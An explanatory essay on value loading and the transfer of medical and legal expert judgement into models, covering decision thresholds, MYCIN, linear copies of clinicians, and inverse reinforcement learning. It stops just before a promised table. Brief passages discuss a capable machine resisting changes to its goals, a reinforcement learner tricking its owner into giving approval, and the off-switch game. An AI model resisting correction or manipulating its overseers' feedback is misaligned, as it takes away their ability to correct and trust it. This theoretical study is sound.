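# Value loading and the transfer of expert judgement into models for medical and legal decisions

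## Value loading and expert judgement: the basic ideas

Value loading means getting a machine to act on the values its makers intend. The difficulty of doing so is the value-loading problem. Philosophers and computer scientists first worked on it with very capable future machines in mind, but developers of models for medicine and law meet a smaller version of it now. They train a model on the work of experts, such as radiologists' readings or arbitrators' awards, in the hope that it will decide as those experts decide or would endorse. That is a transfer of judgement. (It has nothing to do with "distillation", the engineers' word for copying a large model into a small one.)

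Expert judgement here means a trained person's decision in a particular case. Before starting a course of treatment, a doctor reads the test results, estimates how likely the disease is and decides which mistake would be worse. The doctor could explain all this to the patient, but a training set seldom records so much and often holds only one word per patient.

### Why values are hard to write down

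In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2014) imagines a programmer who wants a machine to promote happiness and so needs a function that scores each possible world in proportion to the happiness it contains. No programming language has "happiness" as a built-in term. If the programmer defines it through other human concepts, such as enjoyment, those need definitions too, and the chain has to end in mathematical operators and memory addresses. Bostrom expects the same problem with justice or freedom. Law has a milder version, in which statutes require "reasonable" care because nobody can list every kind of carelessness in advance, and courts decide what is reasonable case by case.

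Timing is also a problem. *Superintelligence 20*, part of an online reading group's guide to the book, explains that a simple machine may be unable to represent any value people would recognise, while a very capable one may resist attempts to change its goals.

The oldest proposal is to state the values directly. *Superintelligence 14*, from the same guide, gives Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics as the famous example, and notes that people would have to both work out what they value and code it precisely. Another proposal is to infer values from behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes what someone does and searches for the goal that would explain it. People then don't have to define their values, but a later proof shows that a program cannot infer them from behaviour without some assumption about how people err.

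A machine can also learn from approval. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed an agent that estimates how highly an overseer would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. *Superintelligence 21*, which quotes the proposal, also explains why it matters how a machine uses such feedback. Suppose its owner keeps calling certain actions "friendly". A plain reinforcement learner, which maximises a reward signal, would gain by getting the owner to say the word more often, even through trickery. A value learner treats the word as evidence about something else, and tricking the owner would make that evidence less reliable.

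More recently, developers have written principles in ordinary language, in a document they call a constitution, and trained models on them. They are again stating values directly, but in a form that Bostrom's programmer did not have. A large language model, which learns to produce text by training on very large amounts of text, can work with the word "happiness" without a definition in machine terms.

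The computer scientist Ernest Davis thought Bostrom had exaggerated the difficulty of value loading. In a review that *Superintelligence 20* quotes at length, Davis called understanding ordinary human ethics "one of the easier problems facing AI". A machine able to manipulate people would need that understanding anyway, and Davis could not see what would then stop engineers from making it follow the morality it understood. He suggested naming a set of admirable dead people and telling the machine to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. One member of the reading group suspected that much of the difficulty lay in specifying what "disapprove" means.

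Language models have made Davis's first point look strong. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* discusses the debate over whether the problem's best-known theorists should revise their views, given that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, follows directions and stays within moral limits fairly well. But a model can describe a value correctly and still act on something else, so fluency about ethics answers only part of the question. Researchers are also somewhat vague about what they are trying to load. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), a Google Research study of 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, found that most never define values and instead rely on "preferences", which can reduce a complicated commitment to a choice between two options.

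### Machines that stay uncertain about what people want

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues that if nobody can write an objective down completely, engineers should stop building machines that treat their objective as certain. Instead, a machine should aim at what people want, begin unsure what that is, and treat human behaviour as evidence about it. One of his examples is medical treatment, where the preferences of the patient, the relatives, the doctor and the insurer all matter, and no one knows them all at the outset.

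*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) turns the idea into a small game. A robot is considering an action but does not know its value to a human. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth zero), or announce the plan and let the human stop it. Suppose the robot gives the plan a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2. If the robot announces the plan and the human stops it exactly when it is bad, the expected value is 0.6 × 10, or 6. The robot does best by letting the human switch it off, and it gains more from this the more uncertain it is about the plan.

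That result depends on the human judging well. In the same example, if the person judged plans correctly only six times in ten, the value of asking would fall to 2, no better than acting at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the case of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to put a big red off switch within the child's reach. They also show that a robot certain of its objective should defer only to a perfectly rational human. The case for deference therefore depends on both the machine's uncertainty and the person's reliability, and in medicine and law the person's reliability can be measured. The game also includes only one human, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave adding a second to future work, whereas a hospital ward or a courtroom always has several.

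Current training methods do not fit this proposal well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and the first model is then trained to give answers that the second predicts will rank highly. *AssistanceZero* (2025), which develops Russell's approach, argues that rewarding single, highly rated replies discourages an assistant from asking what the user wants. Its alternative, however, needs a realistic model of how people respond to the assistant.

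In *Ambitious vs narrow value learning*, Christiano separates two aims that differ in how much a machine must learn about human values. The ambitious aim is to learn what a person wants over the very long run, well enough to pursue it after that person's death. This requires settling questions about which people are unsure and inconsistent, such as how to balance their own welfare against other people's. The narrow aim is to learn what someone wants in the task at hand, such as an appointment on Tuesday that inconveniences nobody. Christiano thinks researchers have dismissed the narrow aim too quickly, but doubts that it is enough for machines whose plans go far beyond human ones.

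Medical and legal models fall under narrow value learning, and imitation is its simplest form, according to *What is narrow value learning?*. A narrow task can still involve disputed values. For example, judges often disagree about bail. Weisenthal (2025) argues in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* that imitation alone cannot solve the problem a patient and a clinician face in choosing a treatment, though it may still be useful to them.

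### Four parts of an expert decision

We can divide an expert decision into reading the facts, predicting outcomes, weighing them and giving reasons. For example, a doctor may see a patient who has a long cough and weight loss but a negative sputum test. The doctor reads the X-ray and the history, estimates the chance of tuberculosis, and weighs months of possibly needless drugs against the risk of leaving the disease untreated. The doctor then explains the choice to the patient, who may refuse it. A judge at a bail hearing reads the charge and the record and predicts whether the defendant will come back to court. The judge weighs the harm of jailing someone who would have returned against the harm of a missed trial, and gives reasons that a higher court can examine.

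Since the 1950s, researchers in medical decision analysis have separated probability, the chance that something happens, from utility, a number for how good or bad it would be. One way to find a utility is the standard gamble, in which a patient chooses between living with an illness for certain and taking a gamble between full health and death. If the patient finds the two equally attractive when the chance of full health is 80%, life with the illness has a utility of 0.8 for that patient.

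Law fits the scheme less well. When two companies dispute what a clause in their contract means, there may be no future event to predict, and the judge decides largely by working out which reading has better reasons behind it. A doctor can have a sound hunch and explain it later, but a court that openly did the same would make an appeal more likely.

### The decision threshold

Where a decision does turn on a probability, a short calculation shows how values enter. Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease. Let c_FP be the cost of a false alarm (a false positive: treating someone healthy) and c_FN the cost of a miss (a false negative: leaving someone ill untreated). Treating everyone with this probability has an expected error cost of (1 − p) × c_FP, because the error happens only when the patient is healthy. Treating no one costs p × c_FN. Treatment is the better choice when

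p × c_FN > (1 − p) × c_FP,

and rearranging gives

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. At a 15% probability of disease, the expected loss is 0.85 from treating and 1.35 from waiting, so the doctor should treat even though the patient is probably healthy.

The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer brought this reasoning into medicine in the 1970s. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) sets out their version, which starts from four costs because correct decisions have costs too. For example, a patient who needs a toxic drug still suffers its side effects. The cost of a miss is therefore the extra cost of leaving an ill patient untreated compared with treating them, and the cost of a false alarm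 is the extra cost of treating a healthy patient compared with leaving them untreated.

Few doctors could put numbers on all four, so Nixon and colleagues start from p and work out how many times as bad as needless treatment a miss must be before treatment makes sense. This ratio is (1 − p) / p. Their example is a healthy 40-year-old woman with bacteria in her urine and no symptoms, whose chance of developing symptoms is about 6%. Antibiotics make sense only if failing to treat her is about 16 times as bad as treating her needlessly. They doubt that it is, and would wait. At a probability of 20%, the ratio falls to 4.

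The threshold should depend on the disease, the treatment and the patient. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want near certainty before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion. Differences between patients matter too. For example, two doctors could each see a patient with a 20% chance of tuberculosis and rightly make different decisions. One patient lives a day's journey from the clinic and may not come back, so the doctor counts a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm and treats. The other patient can return next week and has a weak liver, which the drugs could damage, so the doctor counts a miss as only twice as bad, has a threshold of 33%, and waits.

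Doctors also weigh errors differently when the patient is the same. Sreeramareddy, Rahman and colleagues (2014), in *Intuitive weights of harm for therapeutic decision making in smear-negative pulmonary Tuberculosis*, interviewed 242 physicians in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh about patients like the one with the cough. The physicians rated the harm of each kind of error on a ten-point scale. In India the median weights were 9 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm, which gives a treatment threshold of 10%. In Bangladesh they were 8 and 4.5, which gives 36%. Doctors acting on those weights would treat a patient with a 20% chance of tuberculosis in India but not in Bangladesh.

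Some of this variation was probably error rather than value disagreement, which arises when competent people weigh the same considerations differently. The physicians across the three countries put the risk of dying from the treatment at 0.7%, about eight times the published figure of 0.09%. When Sreeramareddy and colleagues recalculated the harms from published rates of death and illness, the overall threshold fell from 25% to 5.9%, and most of the gap between the countries closed. The lower threshold can't simply be taken as correct either, because it leaves out whatever else the doctors considered in their ratings. Still, a model that learned the 25% threshold from these doctors would have learned their mistake about drug safety along with their priorities.

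Courts also use thresholds, which they express in words. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, then under the formula, conviction requires a probability of guilt above 10/11, or about 91%. The usual civil standard, "more likely than not", sets the threshold at 50% and so treats a mistake against either party as equally bad.

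A developer who leaves a model's cut-off at 50% treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, knowingly or not. *ΔCt-informed, calibrated logistic regression accurately attributes mecA in Staphylococcus aureus-positive wound specimens* presents a model that helps to detect MRSA, a bacterium resistant to common antibiotics, and reports its accuracy at what it calls a neutral threshold of 50%. It states that this threshold gives a missed resistant infection the same weight as a false alarm, and warns that it is not a general guide to treatment. Other developers avoid choosing a single threshold. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral*, on a heart test, gives the consequences per 1,000 patients at thresholds from 5% to 30%, so that readers can choose one that fits their priorities.

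The formula covers only two states and two actions, and it puts every harm on one scale. The classic version also assumes that the probability and the harms are independent. This assumption can fail when, for example, the severe form of a disease is both easier to spot and worse to miss. *The threshold model revisited* relaxes it.

### Choices inside medical equations and language models

Value loading and the transfer of expert judgement into models predate AI. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024), a review in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, illustrates this with an equation that doctors use daily. The equation uses the level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood, because measuring the filtering directly is laborious. The result helps to decide drug doses and who may receive a transplant.

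The developers of the kidney function equation chose whose data to fit it to, and most of the original participants were Black or White, so nobody knew how well it worked for many other groups. The developers also chose to aim for estimates close to the measured filtration rate. Other people then chose the cut-offs at which an estimate triggers a decision. Until 2021, guidelines also recommended adjusting the result according to whether the patient was Black, which made the estimate closer to the measured rate. Major hospitals began to challenge the adjustment in 2020, partly because it could delay a Black patient's eligibility for a transplant. A national task force then recommended a new equation without race, to balance accuracy against equity. More data could not have settled how much accuracy to give up for equity.

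The choices are harder to find in a language model. A review by Yu and colleagues describes a boy of 14 who has always been short, at the tenth percentile for height, and has no clear hormone deficiency. They gave the case to GPT-4 in three roles. As the boy's specialist, it wrote a strong request for growth hormone; as the insurer, it refused; as the parents, it wrote a kind letter advising against treatment. These results are limited evidence of hidden values because two of the prompts specified the conclusion. The specialist was to request approval, and the parents were to discourage their son. Only the insurer's prompt left the answer open. The results do show that the model can write a fluent clinical argument on behalf of whichever party the user names. Isaac Kohane, who co-wrote the review, made a similar point in a 2025 talk. Harvard Medical School's *AI is Making Medical Decisions*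 (2025) reports that he discussed a case in which the model's advice changed with the frame of reference, although the patient and the facts stayed the same.

Yu and colleagues also ask whose values a model has before anyone steers it. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with the help of about 40 contractors, chosen partly for their sensitivity to the preferences of different groups. Asking patients instead would not solve the problem, because their answers vary with how the interviewer frames the question, and an average of many patients' answers may suit none of them.

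### Five things to train on

The training target is what a model learns to reproduce or score well on. Developers of medical and legal models can choose from five main kinds.

| Training target | Medical example | Legal example |
|---|---|---|
| Past decisions | Diagnoses that clinicians made for real patients | Awards that arbitrators issued in earlier disputes |
| Labels | A radiologist's answer to whether an X-ray shows pneumonia | A person's answer to whether a photograph shows a broken rule |
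| Outcomes | The pain that patients report in an X-rayed knee | Whether released defendants came back to court |
| Scored answers | Physicians' scores for a chatbot's advice about a symptom | Lawyers' scores for a model's draft memo |
| Written principles | An instruction to send anyone with signs of a stroke to emergency care | An instruction to set out both sides' arguments before proposing a ruling |

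Past decisions reflect the expert's reading, prediction and weighing, but don't show them separately. If a record shows only that a doctor treated a patient, the doctor could have seen a 30% chance of disease and had a treatment threshold of 25%, or seen a 12% chance and had a threshold of 10%. The reasons survive only if someone wrote them down, which arbitrators and judges do more often than radiologists.

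A label is the answer attached to a training example. People often supply labels only because a developer asked, with no patient or defendant waiting on the answer. Even a label based on a careful reading of the facts can be a poor guide to what the same person would do with something at stake.

Training a model on outcomes rather than expert judgements can keep it from learning the experts' mistakes. Yu and colleagues cite a model that detected signs in knee X-rays missed by radiologists' standard severity grades. These signs explained part of the difference in pain between Black and White patients. But outcomes don't supply the value judgements a decision needs. If a model predicts that a defendant has a 20% chance of missing court, somebody still has to decide whether that is too high for release. Somebody also has to choose to predict missed hearings rather than something else that can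 happen after release.

Scored answers let experts judge a whole reply, including its reasons and tone, and approve answers they would never have written themselves. But the scores record approval, which has the weakness shown by the "friendly" example. Written principles come closest to stating openly how considerations are weighed, so a patient or litigant could read them and object. The model must still work out what the principles require in a particular case, a skill that takes doctors and judges years to learn.

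A medical or legal chatbot may combine several of these targets. Its developer might fine-tune a general language model (train it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples) on experts' past answers, then adjust it using scores and principles. If the chatbot later tells a patient with a 15% risk to wait, it can be very hard to find out who set the threshold.

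## Rules stated by experts and equations fitted to their decisions

Long before chatbots, researchers copied expert judgement in two simpler ways. They asked experts for their rules, or they recorded experts' decisions and fitted an equation to them. Asking captures only the knowledge that experts can put into words. Researchers can fit an equation without experts explaining their decisions, but it can copy only what shows up in the decisions recorded.

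### MYCIN's rules

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University developed MYCIN, a program that diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended antibiotics. According to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a chapter in the developers' book, the physicians Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline stated rules at meetings, and Edward Shortliffe, then a medical student, quickly built them into a prototype so that the physicians could see the consequences. The developers had considered storing medical facts as a network, but Cohen and Axline found chains of rules easier to follow and criticise.

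Another chapter, *Knowledge Engineering*, reproduces one of the rules. If an organism is a gram-negative rod (its reaction to a standard stain and its shape), grows without oxygen, came from the blood and probably entered through the gut, then it is probably a *Bacteroides*. When prompted to rate the certainty of this conclusion from 1 to 10, the user typed 9. To advise on a patient, MYCIN started from a goal, such as identifying the organism, and searched for rules that could establish it, then for rules that could establish the conditions of those rules. It prompted the doctor for whatever it could not work out.

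In an evaluation published in 1979, eight specialists rated treatments for ten meningitis cases without knowing which came from MYCIN. They rated MYCIN's choices acceptable 65% of the time, against 42.5% to 62.5% for those of five Stanford specialists. Even so, doctors never used MYCIN in routine care.

The 9 in the rule records only how strongly someone believed the conclusion. The harms of missing a *Bacteroides* infection or giving a toxic drug needlessly had to be weighed separately, when the program chose drugs.

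Collecting the rules was slow. The expert proposed a rule, an engineer entered it and reran old cases, the two discussed anything that went wrong, and the expert tried new cases until another problem appeared. *Knowledge Engineering* calls this slow cycle one of the main problems in building such a system. The engineer knew far less medicine than the expert, and the words a specialist uses with a newcomer are probably too crude for hard problems. Some experts also struggled to assign a certainty to a rule until they saw similar rules and could judge whether the new evidence was stronger or weaker, although the developers had assumed that experts could write each rule without looking at the others. The developers wrote a program, TEIRESIAS, to help specialists correct the rules themselves, but the specialists never routinely used all of it.

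The rules also left out much of the experts' reasoning. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* points out that such rules compress an underlying model of disease. A rule can link a finding to a diagnosis without recording why the link holds, so anyone who wants to justify the rule has to go back to that model.

In law, legislatures have already written down many of the rules. In the 1980s, researchers at Imperial College London translated much of the British Nationality Act 1981 into a logic program that could determine whether someone was a citizen. But the Act requires some applicants to be "of good character", and a program of this kind relies on a person to judge whether they are.

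### What experts cannot put into words

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi had already given a reason to expect this trouble. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", and called such knowledge tacit. For example, people can pick out a familiar face in a crowd without being able to say how. In an earlier book, he described a medical student who sees only the heart and ribs in a chest X-ray while a radiologist talks about the lungs. After some weeks of looking and listening, the student begins to see what the radiologist sees, although nobody has supplied a rule.

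In *Mind over Machine* (1986), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, argued that experts, unlike beginners, don't follow rules. An experienced driver recognizes a situation as similar to earlier ones and responds. If an interviewer insists on rules, the expert recalls the ones that beginners learn. A program built from those rules may become competent but never expert.

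Builders of expert systems could reply that practice makes rules automatic without getting rid of them, so patient questioning should recover them. The MYCIN developers did find that working through a particular case helped experts see what was wrong with a set of rules. But this finding also fits Polanyi's view, because it suggests that experts recognise a bad answer more easily than they state a good rule.

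MYCIN's score against the specialists suggests that stated rules can lead to equally good advice, whether or not experts have those rules in their heads. However, the evaluation used written cases, so somebody had already examined the patient. In ordinary use, much of the tacit work would have been left to the doctor using the program, such as deciding that the organism "probably" came in through the gut.

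Psychologists had meanwhile found a way around the problem. If a skill shows in people's decisions, nobody has to describe it.

### Equations for 29 psychologists

In *Man versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) reanalysed judgements that Paul Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics, from least to most psychotic, using the patients' scores on 11 scales of the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. All the patients had been diagnosed with either psychosis, which involves losing touch with reality, or neurosis, an older term for milder conditions such as chronic anxiety. These diagnoses, which were based on fuller information, served as the correct answers.

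For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weights that best predicted that person's ratings from the scores:

predicted rating = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₁x₁₁

Here x₁ to x₁₁ are the patient's scores and the b's are the weights. The calculation never used the diagnoses, so anything the equation captured about psychosis came from the psychologist.

Meehl had chosen the task because it looked unfavourable to equations. Psychologists believed that psychosis showed in the pattern of a whole profile, so that the meaning of a high score on one scale depended on the other scores, and a weighted sum cannot represent that dependence.

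On average, the psychologists' ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses and the equations had one of 0.31, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The gain was small, but 25 of the 29 equations were more accurate than the psychologist they copied, and none was much less accurate. When Goldberg fitted each equation to only about 86 patients' profiles and tested it on the other patients, it was still more accurate than the psychologist in 72% of comparisons. The best weighted sum of the scores, fitted to the diagnoses themselves, was much more accurate than the psychologists or the equations, with a correlation of 0.46.

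Goldberg's comparison leaves out decision thresholds. Meehl had required the psychologists to spread their ratings over 11 steps in fixed proportions, and a correlation is not affected by where each psychologist would draw the line between the two diagnoses. One psychologist might call every doubtful patient psychotic, for fear of missing a serious illness, and another might do the opposite, yet they would get the same score if they ranked the patients in the same order. The equations copied how the psychologists read profiles but could not copy how they weighed errors, because the data did not show it.

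### The lens model equation

It may seem odd that a copy can be more accurate than the original. The lens model, a standard way of analysing judgement in psychology, explains how. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, illustrate it with doctors who estimate from biopsy slides how long patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, will live. A researcher fits one equation that predicts the doctor's estimates from features of the slides, and another that predicts actual survival from the same features. The doctor's accuracy then breaks down as follows:

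rₐ = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

- **rₐ** is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the judgements and what happened.
- **G** is the correlation between the two equations' predictions. It shows how well the judge's weights agree with the right ones.
- **Rₑ** is the predictability of the task: how closely the best weighted sum of the features follows the outcome.
- **Rₛ** is the judge's consistency: how closely the judge's own equation follows the judgements.
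- **C** is the correlation between what the two equations leave unexplained. It picks up useful knowledge that a weighted sum misses.

Suppose G is 0.9, Rₑ is 0.6 and Rₛ is 0.8. If we ignore the last term, the judge's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 0.43. The copy applies the same weights every time, so its consistency, Rₛ, is 1 and its accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54. The improvement comes entirely from removing inconsistency, such as a doctor rating the same slide differently when tired.

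The last term can make the judge more accurate than the copy. In the example, this term equals C × 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48C. Without it, the judge's accuracy is 0.108 below the copy's, so the judge is more accurate if C is above 0.225.

In Goldberg's figures for the average psychologist, perfect consistency adds about 0.07 to the copy's accuracy, and losing the last term takes away a little under 0.05. The psychologists' departures from their own equations therefore contained some real skill, which the copying discarded along with the mistakes.

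Averaging several people's judgements removes noise and discards less of their skill than fitting an equation does. When Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists, accuracy rose to 0.35. An equation fitted to the average did slightly worse, at 0.33, because little noise remained to remove. But an average requires every psychologist to rate every patient, which few clinics could arrange.

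Calling Rₛ "consistency" assumes that any departure from the fitted equation is an error. A low Rₛ can mean that a judge is erratic, or that the judge sensibly uses a pattern the equation leaves out. Inferring values from behaviour raises the same difficulty on a larger scale, because it also requires an assumption about how people err. When one equation copies several judges, some of the variation it smooths away may reflect their values.

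Mistakes that a judge makes consistently go straight into the weights, as the South Asian physicians' mistake about tuberculosis drugs would have done.

### Equal weights

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes examined whether copies like the psychologists' owed their accuracy to the experts' particular weights. He compared such copies with equations whose weights came from no expert. In one version, a computer drew the weights at random and only their direction was set correctly, so that better grades always counted in an applicant's favour. In another, the measures were converted to a common scale and given equal weights. Dawes called these equations "improper" because nobody had chosen their weights to fit the outcome. The table gives average correlations with the actual outcome.

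| Task | Judges | Copies of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades of graduate students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

Random weights did at least about as well as the copies, and equal weights did better. The useful information in the copies was mostly whether each score should raise or lower the prediction. The exact weights matter little because different weighted sums of the same measures tend to give similar results. If X and Y are unrelated measures on the same scale, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.8.

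Dawes concluded that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one example, doctors coded the biopsies of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of each. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, so an equation fitted to them would have been useless for predicting survival. But the features the same doctors had coded did predict survival when a regression equation combined them.

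*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes an older example from parole. In the 1920s, the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored Illinois prisoners 0 or 1 on each of 21 factors, such as whether they had held a job, and added up the points. The formula was right for 86% of the men it classed as unlikely to violate parole, compared with 85% and 80% for two prison psychiatrists. For men classed as likely to violate, the formula was right for 51%, and the psychiatrists for 30% and 51%. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", whereas the formula classed everyone.

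Anyone building a model to copy parole decisions, rather than to predict what parolees do, would have to choose whose judgement to copy. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes a process in Pennsylvania in which a case began with a recommendation from prison staff, then went to a case analyst and then to an interviewer. An equation fitted to the final decisions would mix their judgements together.

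Equal weights are much less safe when the weights express values. In 1974 the police in Denver wanted a bullet with more power to stop an attacker, and civil liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. The researchers Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked policymakers what mattered. The policymakers named stopping power, serious injury and danger to bystanders, and ballistics experts rated each bullet on all three. The policymakers could not agree on the weights, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal ones. The city council accepted the resulting bullet, which had more stopping power than the existing one and was less likely to injure.

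The new bullet was better than the old one regardless of how the measures were weighted. But eight of the available bullets were not plainly inferior to any other, and choosing among them depended on how much extra injury a gain in stopping power was worth. Dawes notes that weighted sums with different weights tend to agree as long as the measures aren't negatively related. When values conflict, a gain on one measure usually means a loss on another, so the weights can decide the result.

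### Where the copy does not win

Meehl's book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) compared experts with formulas, most of them fitted to outcomes. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled such studies on health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the reverse was true in 6% to 16%. Clinicians did worse relative to formulas when the evidence included interviews.

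Equations fitted to experts' decisions have a weaker record. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, gathered 35 studies covering 52 tasks. They counted the equation as more accurate than the people it was fitted to in 42 of the tasks, although the listed difference rounds to zero in six. On average, the equation's correlation with the right answer was 0.07 higher than theirs. The gain was 0.12 for novices, 0.03 for experts and zero across the medical tasks. The margin of error for experts includes zero.

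A further analysis, which corrected for measurement error and similar flaws, raised the average gain to 0.23, and to 0.35 in medicine. But it covered fewer tasks, and hospitals have to use measurements that still contain errors.

The copy fell furthest behind the people it copied when they estimated IQ from inkblot tests, where its correlation was 0.19 lower for students and up to 0.17 lower for clinicians. It was 0.05 lower for 40 general practitioners deciding whether to prescribe an antidepressant, and 0.06 lower for six experienced interpreters of lie-detector charts. Prison psychologists and case managers who predicted violence among new inmates did exactly as well as their copies. The lie-detector and prison tasks are the closest the collection comes to law. None of the tasks it describes involves a judge deciding a legal dispute, so it offers little guidance on whether an equation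 could copy a judge's decisions.

The result can also depend on how the data are prepared. In 1976 the accounting researcher Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, and found that 77% of the officers were more accurate than the equations fitted to their decisions. Goldberg then rescaled the financial ratios, several of which had a few extreme values, and found that 72% of the equations were more accurate than the corresponding officers. A single ratio, assets to liabilities, classified 80% of the firms correctly, which was better than either the officers or the equations did on average.

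### The broken leg

Meehl's best-known example is a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays. This Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows this will lower the prediction to nearly zero, but a formula with no variable for broken legs will still give 90%.

Adding the fact to an equation may not help much, because there are few cases from which to estimate a rare fact's weight. A weighted sum also has the wrong form for a fact that should override the rest. For example, a company may have the better argument on every point and still lose its case because it sued a day after the legal deadline. The equation would count the late filing as one weak point among several. A rule like MYCIN's can express the override exactly, if someone thought to write it.

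Such failures barely affect scores on the usual tests. If a decisive fact turns up in one case in 200, an equation that misses it every time loses at most half a percentage point of accuracy, and can easily make up for that by removing noise in other cases. Recht argues that scoring by averages largely determines in advance which method will do better. Suppose 70 of 100 patients with identical records respond to a drug. Under common scoring rules, the best prediction for each of them is 70%, and a doctor who sees only those records cannot beat that on average. Recht adds that averages leave out benefits that a doctor or trial judge may consider, and that the individual result matters more than the average to the person concerned.

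Meehl accepted that clinicians may notice things a formula misses, but said they may also see reasons to overrule it where there are none, so somebody should check how often their exceptions turn out to be right. Dawes adds that exceptions can be unfair. If a university admits an applicant with a low score because of some special talent, it rejects an applicant with a higher score whose talents nobody looked for.

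A hospital or court could apply Meehl's test by recording each time someone overrules the formula, along with the reason and the result. For the rarest exceptions, it might take years to collect enough cases to judge.

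## Radiologists and pneumonia: telling skill from priorities

An equation fitted to an expert's decisions can predict the next decision without showing what the expert was trying to achieve. Anyone who wants a model to share the expert's values also needs to know those aims. Suppose a radiologist reports pneumonia more often than colleagues do. The radiologist may think missing a case is far worse than giving someone needless antibiotics, or may weigh the two errors as colleagues do but read films poorly and mistake harmless shadows for infection.

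Two radiologists can give the same report for different reasons. Suppose the true chance of pneumonia on a film is 15%. One radiologist estimates the chance correctly and counts a miss as six times as bad as a false alarm, which gives a decision threshold of 1/7, or about 14%, so they report pneumonia. Another counts the errors as equally bad, which gives a threshold of 50%, but wrongly estimates the chance at 60% and also reports pneumonia. A developer would want to keep the first radiologist's caution and correct the second's misreading, but can't distinguish the two from their reports alone.

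### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the goal behind someone's behaviour and describes that goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published early algorithms for this in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they intended the algorithms for modelling how people and animals learn and for giving machines a goal to pursue. A reward function is usually much shorter than a full description of the behaviour. It can also guide a machine in situations that nobody demonstrated, such as a road that no driver in the training data used.

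Even a perfect expert's decisions don't fully determine the reward function. Doubling every reward leaves those decisions unchanged, and so does adding a bonus for reaching some situation and subtracting it on leaving. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) treats this ambiguity as part of the problem, which no better method can remove. Researchers get round it by adding a reference point. For example, if they know of one way of acting that is worth exactly zero on average in every situation, they can determine the other values.

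Real experts also make mistakes. The usual assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning they choose better options more often and make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. This fits a radiologist who slips now and then, but not one who always misreads the same kind of shadow, because a recurring mistake looks like a preference. Radiologists do seem to have stable habits of this sort. *Idiosyncratic biases in the perception of medical images* found that they agreed with their own earlier judgements more than with one another's.

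### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a program could infer if it assumed nothing about how people err. They split a person into two parts. The reward function R gives every action in every situation a value between −1 and 1. The planner p turns that reward into behaviour, and includes all of the person's skill, bias and confusion. The behaviour itself, called the policy π, specifies what the person does in every situation. So

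p(R) = π.

The program is given the person's full policy π and has to infer the planner p and the reward function R. It can't, because for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. For example, a planner p that outputs π whatever reward function it receives satisfies p(R) = π for every R. Watching the person for longer would not help, since π already specifies everything the person would do.

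Armstrong and Mindermann give three pairs that fit any behaviour at all, which they call degenerate. The right-hand column applies them to the radiologist.

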